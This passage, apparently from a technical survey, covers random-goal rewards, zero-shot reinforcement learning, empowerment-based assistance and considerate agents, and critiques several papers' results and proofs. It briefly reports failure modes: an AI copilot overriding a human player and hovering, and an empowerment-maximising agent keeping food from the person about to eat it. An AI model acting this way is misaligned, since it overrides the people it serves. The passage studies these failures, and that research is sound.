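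A robot whose state consists of dozens of continuous measurements needs a formula that assigns a reward to any state it might encounter, and an untrained neural network can serve as one. The network in *Unsupervised Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning via Functional Reward Encodings* (Frans, Park and colleagues, 2024) uses random weights to combine the measurements into 32 intermediate values, then squashes each value into the range from −1 to 1. It uses more random weights to combine these values into a single reward, which is capped to the same range.

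The network's weights stay fixed once they are drawn, so a given state always earns the same reward. Drawing new weights gives a different goal. Similar states usually earn similar rewards, as they did under SafeLife's simpler random projection, which has only one layer of weights.

Two other techniques also use frozen random networks, but for different purposes. Random network distillation uses one to reward exploration. A second network trains to reproduce the frozen network's outputs on the states the agent has visited, so its error is small in familiar states and large in new ones. The agent receives this error as a bonus. The frozen network's outputs have no value in themselves. The bonus for a state fades as the agent keeps returning to it, whereas a random-network reward stays fixed and can therefore act as a goal.

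Randomised prior functions measure uncertainty about a single task. Several networks train on the same data, and each adds the output of its own frozen random network to its predictions. Training makes these sums agree where there are data. Elsewhere they still differ because the frozen networks differ, and the size of the spread indicates how uncertain the predictions are. The random networks represent different guesses about value under one goal rather than a range of goals.

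### Two thousand random goals

In *Self-Supervised Reinforcement Learning that Transfers using Random Features* (2023), Chen, Zhu and colleagues tested random-network rewards on simulated robots. They generated 2,048 small networks that each assigned a number to every state-action pair. Their system learned from recorded behaviour without reward labels to predict the discounted total of each number over the next 10 or 16 steps, given the starting state and a planned sequence of actions. The predictions don't depend on any one policy because the actions are an input.

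When a new task arrives, the robot acts at random for 2,500 steps and observes the rewards. A regression then finds the weighted sum of the 2,048 random rewards that best matches them, and applying the same weights to the stored predictions gives predictions for the new task. In the basic version, the robot scores 1,024 random action sequences this way, takes the first action of the best one, and plans again. It also lowers the scores of plans on which eight copies of the predictor disagree. The method adapts quickly, but it is not strictly zero-shot because it needs these practice steps.

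The method adapted faster than the four methods Chen and colleagues compared it with, one of which used successor features, on four robot-arm tasks (reaching across a wall, opening a door, turning on a tap and pressing a button). It also did well with a hopping robot and a three-fingered hand. In a separate test, its prediction error on the hopping robot was 25.7, compared with 50.2 for a model that predicts one step at a time. On a double pendulum, the errors were 65 and 395, respectively.

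Returns depended much more on the kind of random function than on the number of networks. On an arm-reaching task, random networks earned a return of 821, random linear functions 189, and second-order polynomials 163. Returns ranged from 765 with 128 networks to 855 with 1,024, a difference about the size of the variation between runs. Five random goals were enough in the gridworld with the crate, but those goals only had to register a loss, whereas these random rewards have to add up to a usable copy of the new reward.

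Several choices favoured the method. The successor-feature agent had trained on the 25 goals furthest from the test goal, and it improved substantially when training and test goals came from the same range. The recordings also contained purposeful behaviour. For the hopping robot, they came from noisy versions of 50 trained policies, 40 of which had learned to stand, jump, run backwards or sprint. Those were the four test tasks, so the data carried information about them even though the random goals did not.

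The method failed most clearly when the robot had to work from camera images, with 42,336 numbers per observation. It roughly matched a leading competitor at reaching and turning on the tap, but did much worse at opening the door. Chen and colleagues suggest that random functions of an image respond to changes in the picture, whether or not they matter to the task. Critics raised the same worry about the compressed screens in SafeLife.

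### Which kinds of random goal help?

Frans and colleagues drew a third of their training goals from random, untrained networks. Another third rewarded reaching one particular state, and the rest were random linear functions of the state. A transformer, the type of network behind language models, takes 32 states with their rewards and compresses them into a short code. Another network learns to predict the rewards of other states from the code, and a policy learns to act well for any code. To set a new task, a user supplies 32 states labelled with their rewards. The reward no longer has to be a weighted sum of fixed features.

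This mixed agent averaged 57 out of 100 across a maze for a four-legged robot, two walking and running robots, and a kitchen with a robot arm. An agent with successor features averaged 18, and one with forward-backward representations, which learn their features by modelling where many policies lead in the long run, averaged 24. Both of these agents received 5,120 labelled states per task. Most of the mixed agent's lead came from the maze and the kitchen, where the other two scored 3 or less. On tasks that rewarded running at a given speed, the mixed agent scored lower than the forward-backward agent, at 34 against 64 for one robot and 20 against 51 for the other.

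In the maze, the researchers also trained agents on every combination of the three kinds of goal, with the same total amount of training.

| Training goals | Reach a place | Move in a direction | Random noise reward | Follow a path | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single states | 66.0 | 6.6 | 23.5 | 8.3 | 26.1 |
| Linear functions | 6.0 | 55.5 | 14.4 | 50.5 | 31.6 |
| Networks | 24.0 | −6.6 | 18.5 | 65.4 | 25.3 |
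| Single states and linear | 54.0 | 67.1 | 10.7 | 55.8 | 46.9 |
| Single states and networks | 52.0 | 5.1 | 19.7 | 58.6 | 33.8 |
| Linear and networks | 8.0 | 47.9 | 14.8 | 58.5 | 32.3 |
| All three | 48.8 | 55.2 | 21.3 | 63.8 | 47.3 |

Random networks alone gave the lowest average. Adding them to the other two kinds of goal raised their average by only 0.4, well within the variation between runs. Random networks did best on paths and were useless for moving in a given direction, where the agent's score was negative. Each kind of goal mainly prepared the agent for similar tasks.

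In proposing the future-task penalty, Krakovna and colleagues expected goals of the form "reach this state" to cover most others, yet practice on single states left the maze agent almost unable to follow a path or keep to a direction. The expectation and the result can both be right. An agent that can reach every place in a maze is able to walk any path through it, so a perfect measure of reachability would register the loss of a path. But the maze agents had only the skills they had practised, and any real penalty will also depend on learned estimates.

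The random prior was based partly on knowledge of the environment. Half of the single-state goals were states that the recorded robot reached a little later. Frans and colleagues also biased the linear functions towards simple ones, and for the running robots they added speed and posture to the encoder's input because the test rewards depended on them. They call their choice of prior "somewhat ad hoc" and leave open whether a best one exists.

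### What the environment adds to an uninformative prior

Ollivier (2025), in *Tackling the Zero-Shot RL Loss Directly*, explains why practice on random goals can help even when the goals have no structure. He uses a white noise prior, under which the reward in each state is independent of the reward in every other. The ways of collecting reward still have structure, because the agent can only move as the environment allows.

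For example, an agent might have to enter one of two one-way corridors, each five squares long. A white-noise goal assigns an unrelated number to each of the ten squares. The agent can collect either the five on the left or the five on the right, so it only needs to know which side has the larger discounted total. A single feature is enough to determine this, with value γ^t on the t-th square of the left corridor and −γ^t on the t-th square of the right one. The feature reflects the layout of the corridors, although the prior over goals contains no information about them.

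Ollivier's objective is the average return over goals from the prior, when the agent sees each goal only through a short code. He proves that researchers can optimise the features directly for this objective when the prior is over white-noise rewards, rewards that change little from one step to the next, single target states, or several targets with random weights. Under white noise, the best way to use a set of features is to fit the reward as a weighted sum of them and follow the optimal policy for the fitted reward. Successor features do this, so the method implicitly assumes a white-noise prior.

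The features that are best on average can be very narrow. Suppose the agent can go anywhere and stay there, γ is close to 1, and the code is a single number. The optimal feature is then zero everywhere except in two states. The agent compares the rewards of those two states, goes to the better one and ignores all the others. If the rewards are independent draws from a standard normal distribution, it earns 0.56 per step on average. With a hundred states, the best state would give about 2.5 per step. Smoother random rewards only change the two states where the feature is nonzero. Ollivier suggests mixing in sparse goals, which force the features to distinguish between states everywhere, but he ran no experiments and says it is unclear how much this would help.

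In a companion paper, *Which Features are Best for Successor Features?*, Ollivier (2025) shows that the choice of prior matters less for agents that stay close to a reference policy, such as the one that produced the training data. For these agents, the best features are the same for random target states, dense random rewards and scattered sparse rewards, up to a small error. The features depend on how the reference policy moves through the environment, and when γ is close to 1 they capture slow, long-range differences between states. The three priors agree because the gain from a small change in behaviour is quadratic in the rewards. The best features therefore depend on the prior only through the average product of the rewards at each pair of states, which is essentially the same in all three families. The result does not cover agents free to depart from the reference policy, and Ollivier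 gives no algorithm for learning the features.

### Drawing the goals from behaviour

Bendib, Perrin-Gilbert and Sigaud (2026), in *Improving Zero-Shot Offline RL via Behavioral Task Sampling*, argue that random goals are a poor choice even when the features are good. Most successor-feature methods sample their training weight vectors uniformly from all directions in feature space. But a robot's body limits its behaviour, which varies along only a few of those directions. In a space with many dimensions, a random direction is nearly at right angles to those few, so every policy earns about the same reward and the agent learns little about which is better.

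They prove that the variance of returns between policies, averaged over random goals, is

(λ₁ + λ₂ + … + λ_d) / d,

where d is the number of features and each λ is the variance of behaviour along one direction. If behaviour varies along five directions with a variance of 1 each, the average is 0.1 with 50 features and 0.005 with 1,000. They call this signal dilution. It is a difficulty for learning and not a flaw in the goals as such, since halving every reward leaves the best policy unchanged. An agent with exact values would be unaffected, but for an agent that learns from noisy estimates the differences disappear in the noise.

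Their alternative derives goals from recorded behaviour. They cut 10,000 random stretches out of the recordings, add up the discounted features along each, and use the direction of the total as a goal, the one for which that stretch scores highest. They then fit a smooth distribution to these goals and train on draws from it, leaving everything else unchanged. They tested this on three simulated robots with four tasks each, including walking, running and jumping. The table gives average returns, with the variation in brackets.

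| Source of training goals | Cheetah | Walker | Quadruped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random directions | 464 (± 60) | 560 (± 42) | 634 (± 124) |
| Whole recordings | 482 (± 37) | 488 (± 11) | 421 (± 30) |
| Short stretches of recordings | 512 (± 24) | 579 (± 25) | 678 (± 43) |
| Distribution fitted to short stretches | 579 (± 25) | 611 (± 23) | 704 (± 64) |

Random goals therefore gave 80%, 92% and 90% of the return from the fitted distribution, and the difference on the Quadruped is within the variation. Across all the feature-learning methods Bendib and colleagues tried, goals from behaviour improved the average return by 20%, with better results in 13 of 15 comparisons and about equal results in the other two. Those results used 50 features. With 750 or 1,000, agents trained on random goals failed almost completely on the Cheetah and the Walker, while the others did not. Mixing in random goals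 generally worsened performance.

The shortfall was thus modest with few features and severe with many, and AUP could have a similar problem. If an auxiliary objective gives about the same reward whatever the agent does, its attainable utility hardly changes when the agent causes damage, and errors in the estimates could easily be larger than that change. Adding features to cover more of what people might want makes this worse unless the goals also concentrate on the ways the world can actually vary.

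However, it would be risky to base a side-effect penalty on goals drawn from recorded behaviour. The recordings came from robots that explored with random network distillation, so they show what the robot's body can do but not what people want. They also leave out what nobody has done yet, and Bendib and colleagues acknowledge that feasible but rarely observed behaviour may be under-represented. If no recording shows anyone arranging flowers, the goals will give the vase little weight, even though the random goals were meant to cover wants that have not yet come up.

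### Performing a task and leaving it possible

The zero-shot results are better evidence about random goals than a count of broken vases, because they include a later task. But researchers chose those tasks, which were running, jumping, reaching a spot in a maze and opening a microwave. Bendib and colleagues note that benchmark tasks usually encourage behaviour that suits the physics of the environment, which helps explain why a prior built from such behaviour does well on them. A high score shows that the prior resembled the benchmark, but it doesn't show whether either resembles what people will want.

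The tests also reset the environment before each task. A robot that wrecked the kitchen during one task would find it intact at the start of the next, so the score doesn't reward leaving things as they were. And the agent learns the new reward before it acts. Ollivier shows that under this assumption, the best policy for each code is the optimal policy for the average of the goals that share it. Where possible, the agent goes straight to the state with the highest expected reward and stays there. The argument for option value assumes that the agent must act before it finds out more about the goal. Here it will learn nothing more, so it has no reason to keep alternatives open.

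These methods could still be useful for computing an impact penalty. A system that can estimate values for thousands of goals at once could compare them before and after an action with far less computation than one that learns a separate value function for each goal. None of these papers tries this, and the estimates would be least reliable in the situations where the penalty matters most. Frans and colleagues report that some of their agent's runs failed when it entered states unlike those in its training data, and a room damaged in a new way is likely to be such a state.

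Even perfect estimates would describe only what the robot itself can do. In the kitchen benchmark, an arm that can open the microwave whenever a user asks gets a full score, and it would get the same score if it stopped everyone else from opening the door between requests.

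## Maximising a person's influence over what happens next

An assistant could protect people's own ability to act, rather than a robot's ability to do things for them. Empowerment is one measure of that ability, and it requires no list of goals. Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv introduced it in 2005 as a motive for artificial agents that have no task. It is the most information, in bits, that an agent's actions can carry about the future state. Later researchers applied the same formula to the people an agent is supposed to help.

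### Influence in bits

Suppose a person presses one of eight buttons, each of which opens a different door. An observer who sees only the doors can tell which button she pressed. If she uses all the buttons equally often, identifying the button without seeing the doors would take three yes-or-no questions, so the open door gives 3 bits of information about her action. If there are instead four doors, each opened by either of two buttons, the open door narrows the eight buttons down to two, which gives 2 bits.

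Information theorists call this shared quantity mutual information:

I(A; S) = H(S) − H(S | A).

H(S) is the uncertainty about the outcome S before the action A is known, and H(S | A) is the uncertainty once it is known. Empowerment is the highest mutual information, H(S) − H(S | A), that any way of choosing actions would give, also called the capacity of the channel from actions to outcomes. Choosing every action equally often may not reach this maximum when more actions lead to one outcome than to another. For example, if three of four buttons open the same door and the fourth opens a different one, pressing all four equally often gives 0.81 bits. Pressing the fourth button half the time gives 1 bit, the most possible with two doors.

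*Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems* (Jung, Polani and Stone, 2012) describes how to find this maximum with the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm. The algorithm starts by giving every action the same probability, then repeatedly raises the probability of the actions with the most distinctive results. With the four buttons, a single round raises the probability of the odd one out from a quarter to a half.

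Without noise, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of different results, as Salge, Glackin and Polani (2014) note in *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation*. Noise reduces it even when every result remains possible. If the panel opens a door at random half the time, whichever of the eight buttons the person presses, their empowerment falls from 3 bits to 0.78.

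Over several steps, A becomes the sequence of actions and S the final state. In a world without chance events, empowerment is therefore the logarithm of the number of states an agent could reach by a deadline. This is close to a uniform prior over single-state goals, but the logarithm changes how much each loss counts. In a room with ten vases, an agent with time to break any of them can bring about 1,024 combinations of whole and broken vases, or 10 bits. Each breakage halves that number and lowers empowerment by exactly 1 bit, so the tenth vase counts as much as the first. By contrast, the relative reachability penalty almost stops growing after a few vases.

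### From the robot's options to the person's

An agent that maximises its own empowerment avoids breaking down, because a disabled agent has no influence over anything. AUP tries to suppress this drive for self-preservation. *Empowerment As Replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics* (Salge and Polani, 2017) retains the drive but also has the robot maximise the *person's* empowerment. The paper offers this as a rough substitute for science-fiction writer Isaac Asimov's rule that a robot must not harm people, since a robot can estimate influence without interpreting the word "harm".

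In one simulation, a laser blocks a person's way but can't hurt the robot. The person's empowerment is highest when the robot stands in the beam and lets her pass, but only while she is close enough to get past the beam within the time considered. If the robot stands right beside her, her empowerment drops because the robot is in her way.

To calculate any of this, the robot needs a time horizon and a model of the person, including her possible actions and what she can perceive. Salge and Polani acknowledge that a short horizon is misleading when a restriction now prevents damage later, as environmental laws do. They also note that control over a shared object is limited, so more control for the robot can mean less for the person. The same can happen between two people. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) reports simulations in which helping one person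 often reduced a bystander's empowerment.

*AvE* (Du, Tiomkin and colleagues, 2020) compares this kind of help with goal inference, in which an assistant infers a person's goal from her actions. Heavy blocks trapped a simulated person in a small grid, and the assistant could move the blocks. It estimated her empowerment by simulating 1,000 possible futures and taking the logarithm of the number of distinct end states. The table gives the share of trials in which she reached her goal and the average number of steps in those trials.

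| Assistant | Person trapped in a corner | Person trapped in the centre |
|---|---|---|
| Goal inference, two candidates including the true goal | 100% (4.35) | 100% (2.57) |
| Goal inference, two candidates, true goal missing | 92% (4.51) | 55% (3.3) |
| Goal inference, every square a candidate | 90% (4.35) | 50% (2.27) |
| Empowerment | 100% (5.24) | 100% (4.8) |
| Variance of end states | 99% (8.79) | 100% (6.71) |

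Goal inference was faster when the assistant had a short, correct list of possible goals. Without one, the assistant sometimes put a block on the person's goal. The person then waited beside the block, which gave the assistant no further evidence, and neither of them moved again. An assistant maximising her empowerment would have cleared the block, whatever her goal was.

The last row is an easily computed substitute that Du and colleagues needed for continuous movement, where counting end states makes no sense. It measures how widely the end states are spread, which can be greater even when there are fewer of them. A person who can end up at position 0 or position 10 has 1 bit of empowerment and a variance of 25, while a person who can reach any whole number from 0 to 7 has 3 bits and a variance of 5.25.

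Du and colleagues used this substitute in a study where 20 people played a game of landing a spacecraft between two flags. An AI copilot could override their controls but could not see the flags. Players landed successfully 17% of the time with an ordinary copilot, and 33% of the time when the copilot also earned a small bonus for the variance of the craft's possible positions. The bonus made the copilot slow and steady the craft.

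The method still included a goal, since both copilots also earned reward for landing in the right place. The researchers chose the size of the influence bonus by how often simulated pilots landed. When the bonus was larger, the copilot overrode the player and hovered, because landing at one site would have ruled out the others.

It is also unclear whose influence the bonus increased. Random manoeuvres of the craft determined the score, and the player and the copilot were both steering, so the bonus rewarded making the craft controllable more than giving the player control over it. Players agreed that the copilot with the bonus made parts of the task easier. They also rated their own control higher with it, averaging 4.7 out of 7 against 3.6, but this difference was not significant after correction for the number of questions.

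### Influence that a person actually uses

Empowerment depends on the best possible mix of actions, which nobody observes. Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, replaced it with effective empowerment, the information that a person's actions carry under the behaviour she actually follows:

E = expected value of Σ γ^t I(a_t; s⁺ | s_t).

Here a_t is her action at step t, s_t is the current state, and s⁺ is the state a random number of steps later. As in the future-task method, the chance of stopping at each step is 1 − γ. Because of the sum, the assistant has a reason to lead her towards situations where she will have influence later as well as now.

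An assistant can learn to estimate this quantity from experience. It trains one set of networks to recognise which future state followed from a situation and the person's action, and another set to recognise it from the situation alone. The assistant's reward is the difference between their scores for the future that followed. The difference is large when knowing the person's action makes that future much easier to recognise, which means the action affected what happened.

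In the grid with two blocks, the new method did about as well as Du and colleagues' variance score but learned more slowly. With five or more blocks, the variance score did worse than an assistant that acted at random, and the new method did much better than both. Myers and colleagues also tested the new method in Overcooked, a two-player cooking game, with a simulated cook trained by imitation.

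| Kitchen | Effective empowerment | Reward inference | Variance score | Random assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric Advantages | 72.0 | 60.3 | 36.7 | 59.4 |
| Coordination Ring | 8.4 | 6.0 | 5.7 | 6.0 |
| Cramped Room | 91.3 | 39.2 | 5.1 | 69.3 |

No real person took part, and only one method consistently beat random moves. Still, that method never received the game's score as a reward, and it beat an assistant that tried to infer what the cook wanted.

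Dropping the maximum changes what the measure protects. Suppose the person at the eight-button panel presses the same button every day. Her empowerment is 3 bits, but her effective empowerment is zero because her action is fully predictable. If the other seven buttons stopped working, her effective empowerment would stay at zero. Myers and colleagues present the focus on current behaviour as an advantage, since the assistant helps people reach the states they want instead of all states. But random auxiliary objectives were supposed to protect options that nobody uses yet.

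### What the link to reward assumes

Myers and colleagues also ask when raising effective empowerment helps a person get what she wants. Their theorem states that, for γ close enough to 1,

√E ≤ (β / e) · J.

J is the person's average discounted reward over a prior on goals, on a scale from 0 to 1. β describes how reliably she chooses the better action, and e is about 2.718. Rearranging the inequality shows that J is at least (e / β)√E, so effective empowerment, E, sets a lower bound on average reward. With β at 10 and E at 4, that bound would be 0.54. The theorem does not imply that an assistant that maximises E also maximises J, and it does not guarantee anything about a particular goal.

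The prior formally links the argument to random objectives. Every state gets a random reward, and all ways of dividing a fixed total among the states are equally likely. The rewards are then shifted so that they average zero. AUP's gridworld experiments made a similar assumption, giving every state an unrelated random reward. Myers and colleagues say that the argument can work for other priors, but only with a correction that favours the states people are more likely to want. An assistant can maximise effective empowerment without any goals, but the proof that this is worth doing treats every state as equally likely to matter.

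The theorem also assumes that the person is Boltzmann-rational, meaning she picks each action with probability proportional to exp(βQ), where Q is the action's value under her goal. She is more likely to pick better actions, and a higher β makes her more consistent. Finally, the theorem assumes that some behaviour gives every state a positive chance of occurring.

In the first step of the proof, γ approaches 1 and the future state settles into a long-run pattern that doesn't depend on the present state or on any single action. The person's action is then informative about that state only because it reveals her goal, which shapes everything she does later. So her actions carry at most as much information about the distant future as about her goal. The second step limits how much her actions can reveal about her goal. She reveals little when all actions are about equally good for her, because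 she then chooses almost at random. So if she reveals a lot, her choices must matter to her, and since she tends to choose well, she must be earning reward.

That opening step excludes irreversible damage, the problem that motivated the search for option value. The long-run pattern can be independent of the present only if nothing can be lost for good. If a broken vase stays broken, the distant future depends on whether anyone has broken it. The theorem therefore supports empowerment as a way to help people act in a world that can recover, but not as a guard against irreversible damage.

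A later step also has a gap. The paper proves a lemma that limits the information in a choice by the *range* of the action values, but the proof then substitutes the average gain over choosing at random, which is smaller. If two actions are worth 0 and 1, each is equally likely to be the better one, and β is 1, the person picks the better action 73% of the time. Her choice then carries 0.11 nats of information about her goal (a nat is about 1.44 bits). Her average gain over random choice is 0.23, for which the proof allows only 0.007 nats. This example refutes the step but not the theorem. A simpler bound holds for a single Boltzmann-rational choice: the information in it is at most β times the average gain, which is 0.23 here. So the basic idea that revealing choices are valuable still holds, with a different formula.

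Without these assumptions, a person can gain influence without becoming any more able to achieve her goals. Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026) prove in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* that empowerment is only an upper limit on how much the course of events reveals about a person's goal. Her empowerment can be high because she controls things that no goal involves. Suppose an assistant can give her either the eight doors, which lead everywhere she might want to go, or a dimmer with 1,024 settings for a lamp in an empty room. The doors give her 3 bits of empowerment and the dimmer gives her 10, so an assistant that maximises empowerment would choose the dimmer.

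Perfect revelation does not guarantee success. If someone rewires the panel so that each button opens the wrong door, an observer who knows the wiring can still tell which door she wanted, but she never gets through it. Myers and colleagues' theorem avoids this problem by assuming that she knows how her actions work and adjusts to the assistant. Their prior also rules out the useless dimmer, since every setting of the lamp would matter to some of the goals. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues later compared empowerment, revelation and goal attainment in randomly generated one-step environments that excluded both kinds of failure. The three scores were correlated, but their best states matched only about half the time.

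### Finishing the obvious text

In *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025) applied effective empowerment to language models that suggest code while a programmer types. These assistants often write a long block based on a wrong guess, which the programmer then has to fix. Ellis and colleagues trained models to complete only what the programmer was almost certain to write anyway and to stop where she had a real decision to make.

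The training data came from finished programs, each cut at a random point. A language model estimated the probability of each token (a word or piece of a word) after the cut, and the assistant learned to produce the longest continuation whose combined probability stayed above a threshold. If the next four tokens have probabilities of 0.98, 0.97, 0.95 and 0.40, the running product is 0.98, 0.95, 0.90 and then 0.36. With a threshold of 0.80, the assistant learns to write three tokens and leave the fourth to the programmer. Training needed no human ratings. Gemma-3-27B, the model that played the programmer in the main simulations, also wrote the 4,138 programs.

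In the simulations, a large language model played the programmer on 554 competition problems. It accepted or rejected each of the assistant's suggestions, then wrote up to ten tokens of its own. The comparison assistant had learned to always write the next 20 tokens. The table shows the share of problems solved.

| Simulated programmer | Assistant | Stops at decisions | Always writes 20 tokens | Gain | Best of all the baselines |
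|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | Llama-3.1-8B | 28.2% | 9.7% | 191% | 17.0% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Qwen3-8B | 21.8% | 16.7% | 31% | 19.8% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Qwen3-14B | 24.9% | 14.5% | 72% | 17.4% |
| Gemma-3-27B | Llama-3.1-8B | 17.6% | 7.0% | 151% | 7.0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | Qwen3-8B | 17.8% | 8.6% | 107% | 10.1% |
| Gemma-3-27B | Qwen3-14B | 17.0% | 8.8% | 93% | 10.1% |

Ellis and colleagues report an average gain of 192% over a fine-tuned baseline, but that figure matches only the first row of results. The average over all six rows is about 107%. The method beat every baseline in every pairing, though its lead over the best baseline was as small as 10%. No baseline tested the simulated programmer working alone, so the results don't show whether any of these assistants was better than no assistant.

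Eighteen people then tried the method. Each worked on one of two Python problems, for 25 minutes without help and then for 15 minutes with each of two assistants in random order. Fourteen (78%) said they would rather use the assistant that stops at decisions (p = 0.015). Participants accepted 8.08% of its suggestions, compared with 6.18% for the other, a 31% higher rate. They later deleted about 10 characters per accepted suggestion, compared with 13 for the other. Eleven of the 18 found its suggestions more relevant, which could easily be chance.

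This study compared the preferred assistant with an untrained model limited to 20 tokens, not with the fine-tuned baseline from the simulations. The untrained model interrupted people with about 333 suggestions each, compared with 208 from the preferred assistant, and its suggestions were nearly twice as long. At the reported rates, people accepted about 21 suggestions from the untrained model and only 17 from the preferred assistant. They may have preferred that assistant because it interrupted them less, which is a real benefit but weak evidence about influence.

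The acceptance rate is also a poor guide to usefulness. With Llama-3.3-70B as the programmer, untrained models limited to ten tokens had the highest acceptance rates but solved fewer problems. The study with people measured preferences and keystrokes, not solved problems.

### How much of empowerment is left in the threshold?

Ellis and colleagues derive their threshold from effective empowerment. They consider only the programmer's next token and the mutual information between it and the future text. This cannot exceed the uncertainty about the token itself, so they use that upper limit instead. Calculating the limit exactly would require the programmer's real probabilities, so they estimate it from a language model's probability for the one token that appears in the program. The result measures how surprising that token is.

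The upper limit supports half of the method. If a token is truly predictable, writing it can't give the programmer much effective empowerment, so the assistant takes little away by writing it for her. The other half has less support because an unpredictable choice may have no influence, as the button panel example shows.

| Person at the panel | Empowerment | Effective empowerment | Unpredictability of her next press |
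|---|---|---|---|
| Eight working buttons, presses at random | 3 bits | 3 bits | 3 bits |
| Eight working buttons, always presses the same one | 3 bits | 0 | 0 |
| No button works, presses at random | 0 | 0 | 3 bits |

Every token in a program changes its text, but many choices change nothing else. The name of a counter, such as "i" or "count", may be hard to predict, but it has no effect on what the program does. Choosing between "less than" and "less than or equal to" in a loop can decide whether the program works, yet a model may be 95% sure of the answer. An assistant with a confidence threshold of 0.80 could write the comparison for the programmer and stop to let her name the counter.

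The threshold in the study with people was also much looser than in the simulations. Ellis and colleagues chose it because participants in a pilot preferred it, and it allowed continuations with a total probability as low as 1 in 16. Text with a probability this low is hardly obvious, although probabilities shrink quickly over a long line. The experiments are good evidence that a coding assistant should stop when its prediction of what comes next is uncertain, but much weaker evidence for maximising empowerment, because a designer could have arrived at the same rule without the theory.

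### What counts as a different outcome

Empowerment has no natural scale, because it depends on how finely the model divides actions and outcomes. A lever that moves through one metre offers about 100 outcomes, or 6.6 bits, if the model records its position to the nearest centimetre, and about 10 bits if it records it to the nearest millimetre. With perfect precision and no noise, empowerment can be infinite, as Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013) explain in *Empowerment*. They add that real systems always contain noise, which keeps the number finite. But designers must choose how much noise to model, and that choice can determine whether a lever adds more empowerment than a door.

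Redundant actions cause less trouble. Adding a second button for the same door doesn't raise empowerment, because empowerment depends on distinguishable results. Approximations can lose this property. If most buttons open the same door, an estimate based on random actions will rarely include the button that does something different, so the estimate depends on how many duplicates the designers included.

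Salge and Polani treat the choice of sensors as a hidden setting of the method. If a robot's model of a person includes only her position, the robot will protect her ability to move around. If the model also includes what she can see, the robot will protect her access to different views. They suggest choosing sensors that capture the abilities worth preserving. This is sensible, but designers must then decide what matters to people. Krakovna reached a similar conclusion about reachability when she suggested putting human values into the description of the world.

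### The cost of an exact answer

Exact calculation soon becomes impractical as the number of steps grows. With five actions and ten steps, there are nearly ten million action sequences, and the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm needs the probability of every outcome for each of them. *Efficient Empowerment* (2015) describes the usual sampling version as too slow for a robot to use while operating. In 2013, Salge, Glackin and Polani knew of no general formula for continuous actions.

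Researchers have answered this objection with faster estimates, and results in Overcooked show that a rough estimate can still guide useful behaviour. But each estimate measures something different from the original quantity. Variance measures distance between outcomes, effective empowerment covers only current behaviour, and the code threshold measures surprise. Success with one of them is therefore limited evidence that the original quantity would also work.

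### Swapping the sushi for a vase

Krakovna and colleagues raise an objection that better computers would not resolve. They considered penalising an agent for reducing its empowerment below a baseline. Suppose an agent takes the sushi off the conveyor belt and puts a vase in its place. The vase falls off the end and breaks, but the sushi is still there. The agent has lost the options that involved the vase and gained those that involve the sushi. If it gained as many options as it lost, its empowerment hasn't changed and there is no penalty. A person's empowerment would also stay the same if the agent replaced four of her eight doors with four others.

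Relative reachability and AUP both detect the swap because they compare the two situations goal by goal and then add up the changes. Empowerment adds up the options in each situation before comparing the totals, so gains can cancel losses. This gives random auxiliary objectives a clear advantage here, even though they contain no more information than empowerment about what people want.

An agent that maximises empowerment would save both the vase and the sushi whenever it could, but it would also keep the sushi from the person who is about to eat it. Krakovna and colleagues could not see how to define a penalty based on empowerment that would prevent such interference, and the hovering copilot shows that the problem also arises outside thought experiments. Myers and colleagues mention a family that can travel to fewer places on holiday after having a child. An assistant should not discourage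 them from having a child, even if having one reduces their empowerment.

Effective empowerment partly protects against the swap, because the replacement doors add to a person's score only if she starts using them. But once she got used to them, her score could recover fully, even if they led nowhere she wanted to go. Scoring each door separately would solve this, but the designers would then need a list of goals again.

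## Options lost by other people

A penalty based on an agent's own options protects a person only to the extent that she can do what the agent can. Suppose a robot cooks with peanuts in a shared kitchen and then wipes the counter. It can cook there again immediately, and it could disinfect the room in two steps if a goal required it, so it has kept nearly every option it had. But the next person to use the kitchen has a peanut allergy, and she can't cook anything until someone disinfects the room. Drawing more random goals would not reveal the problem, because each goal would still measure only what the robot could do.

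### Counting other people's returns

Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021), in *Be Considerate*, proposed rewarding an agent for what other people will be able to achieve after it has finished. The agent earns its own reward r₁, multiplied by a weight α₁, at every step. On the step that ends its task in state s′, it earns

α₁ r₁(s, a, s′) + γ α₂ Σ_V P(V) V(s′).

Each V is a value function giving the reward someone can expect to collect from s′ onwards, and P(V) is its probability. The value functions can belong to different people or be different guesses at one person's value function. The weights α₁ and α₂, called "caring coefficients", set how much the agent's own reward counts relative to everyone else's.

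Without discounting, the simple, baseline-free version of Krakovna and colleagues' future-task reward is the special case in which every V describes the agent's own best performance. The new formula allows for people with different abilities and, unlike attainable utility, for people who don't act optimally, since V can describe what someone would actually do in s′.

In the published version of their paper, Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2022) tested the difference in four small kitchen scenarios, including the one with peanuts. One agent used the next cook's value function. Another used the same formula, but as if it would do the next cook's task itself. The table gives the extra steps each agent took, then the extra steps the next cook needed.

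| Scenario | No extra reward | Agent's own future ability | Next cook's ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salad: food spoils if the fridge stays open | 0, task impossible | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| Peanut: the next cook has an allergy | 0, task impossible | 1, task impossible | 2, 0 |
| Salt: the next cook is shorter | 0, task impossible | 1, 1 | 1, 0 |
| Cookies: the next cook needs a hot oven | 0, 0 | 1, −2 | 1, −2 |

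The two methods produced the same behavior when both cooks had the same abilities. In the salt scenario, the agent that considered only its own future put the shaker on the top shelf, where a tall cook can reach it easily but a short one can't. In the last scenario, both agents turned the oven on for the next cook, because this formula rewards helping as well as avoiding harm.

These scenarios show that an agent with the right value function behaves well, but they don't show how it could get one. The researchers gave the agent a correct value function for the next cook, so it knew about the allergy in advance. *Planning to Avoid Side Effects* (Klassen, McIlraith and colleagues, 2022) likewise defines negative side effects by what they do to other agents' ability to act, but for planners that work from explicit rules.

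### How much weight, and for whom

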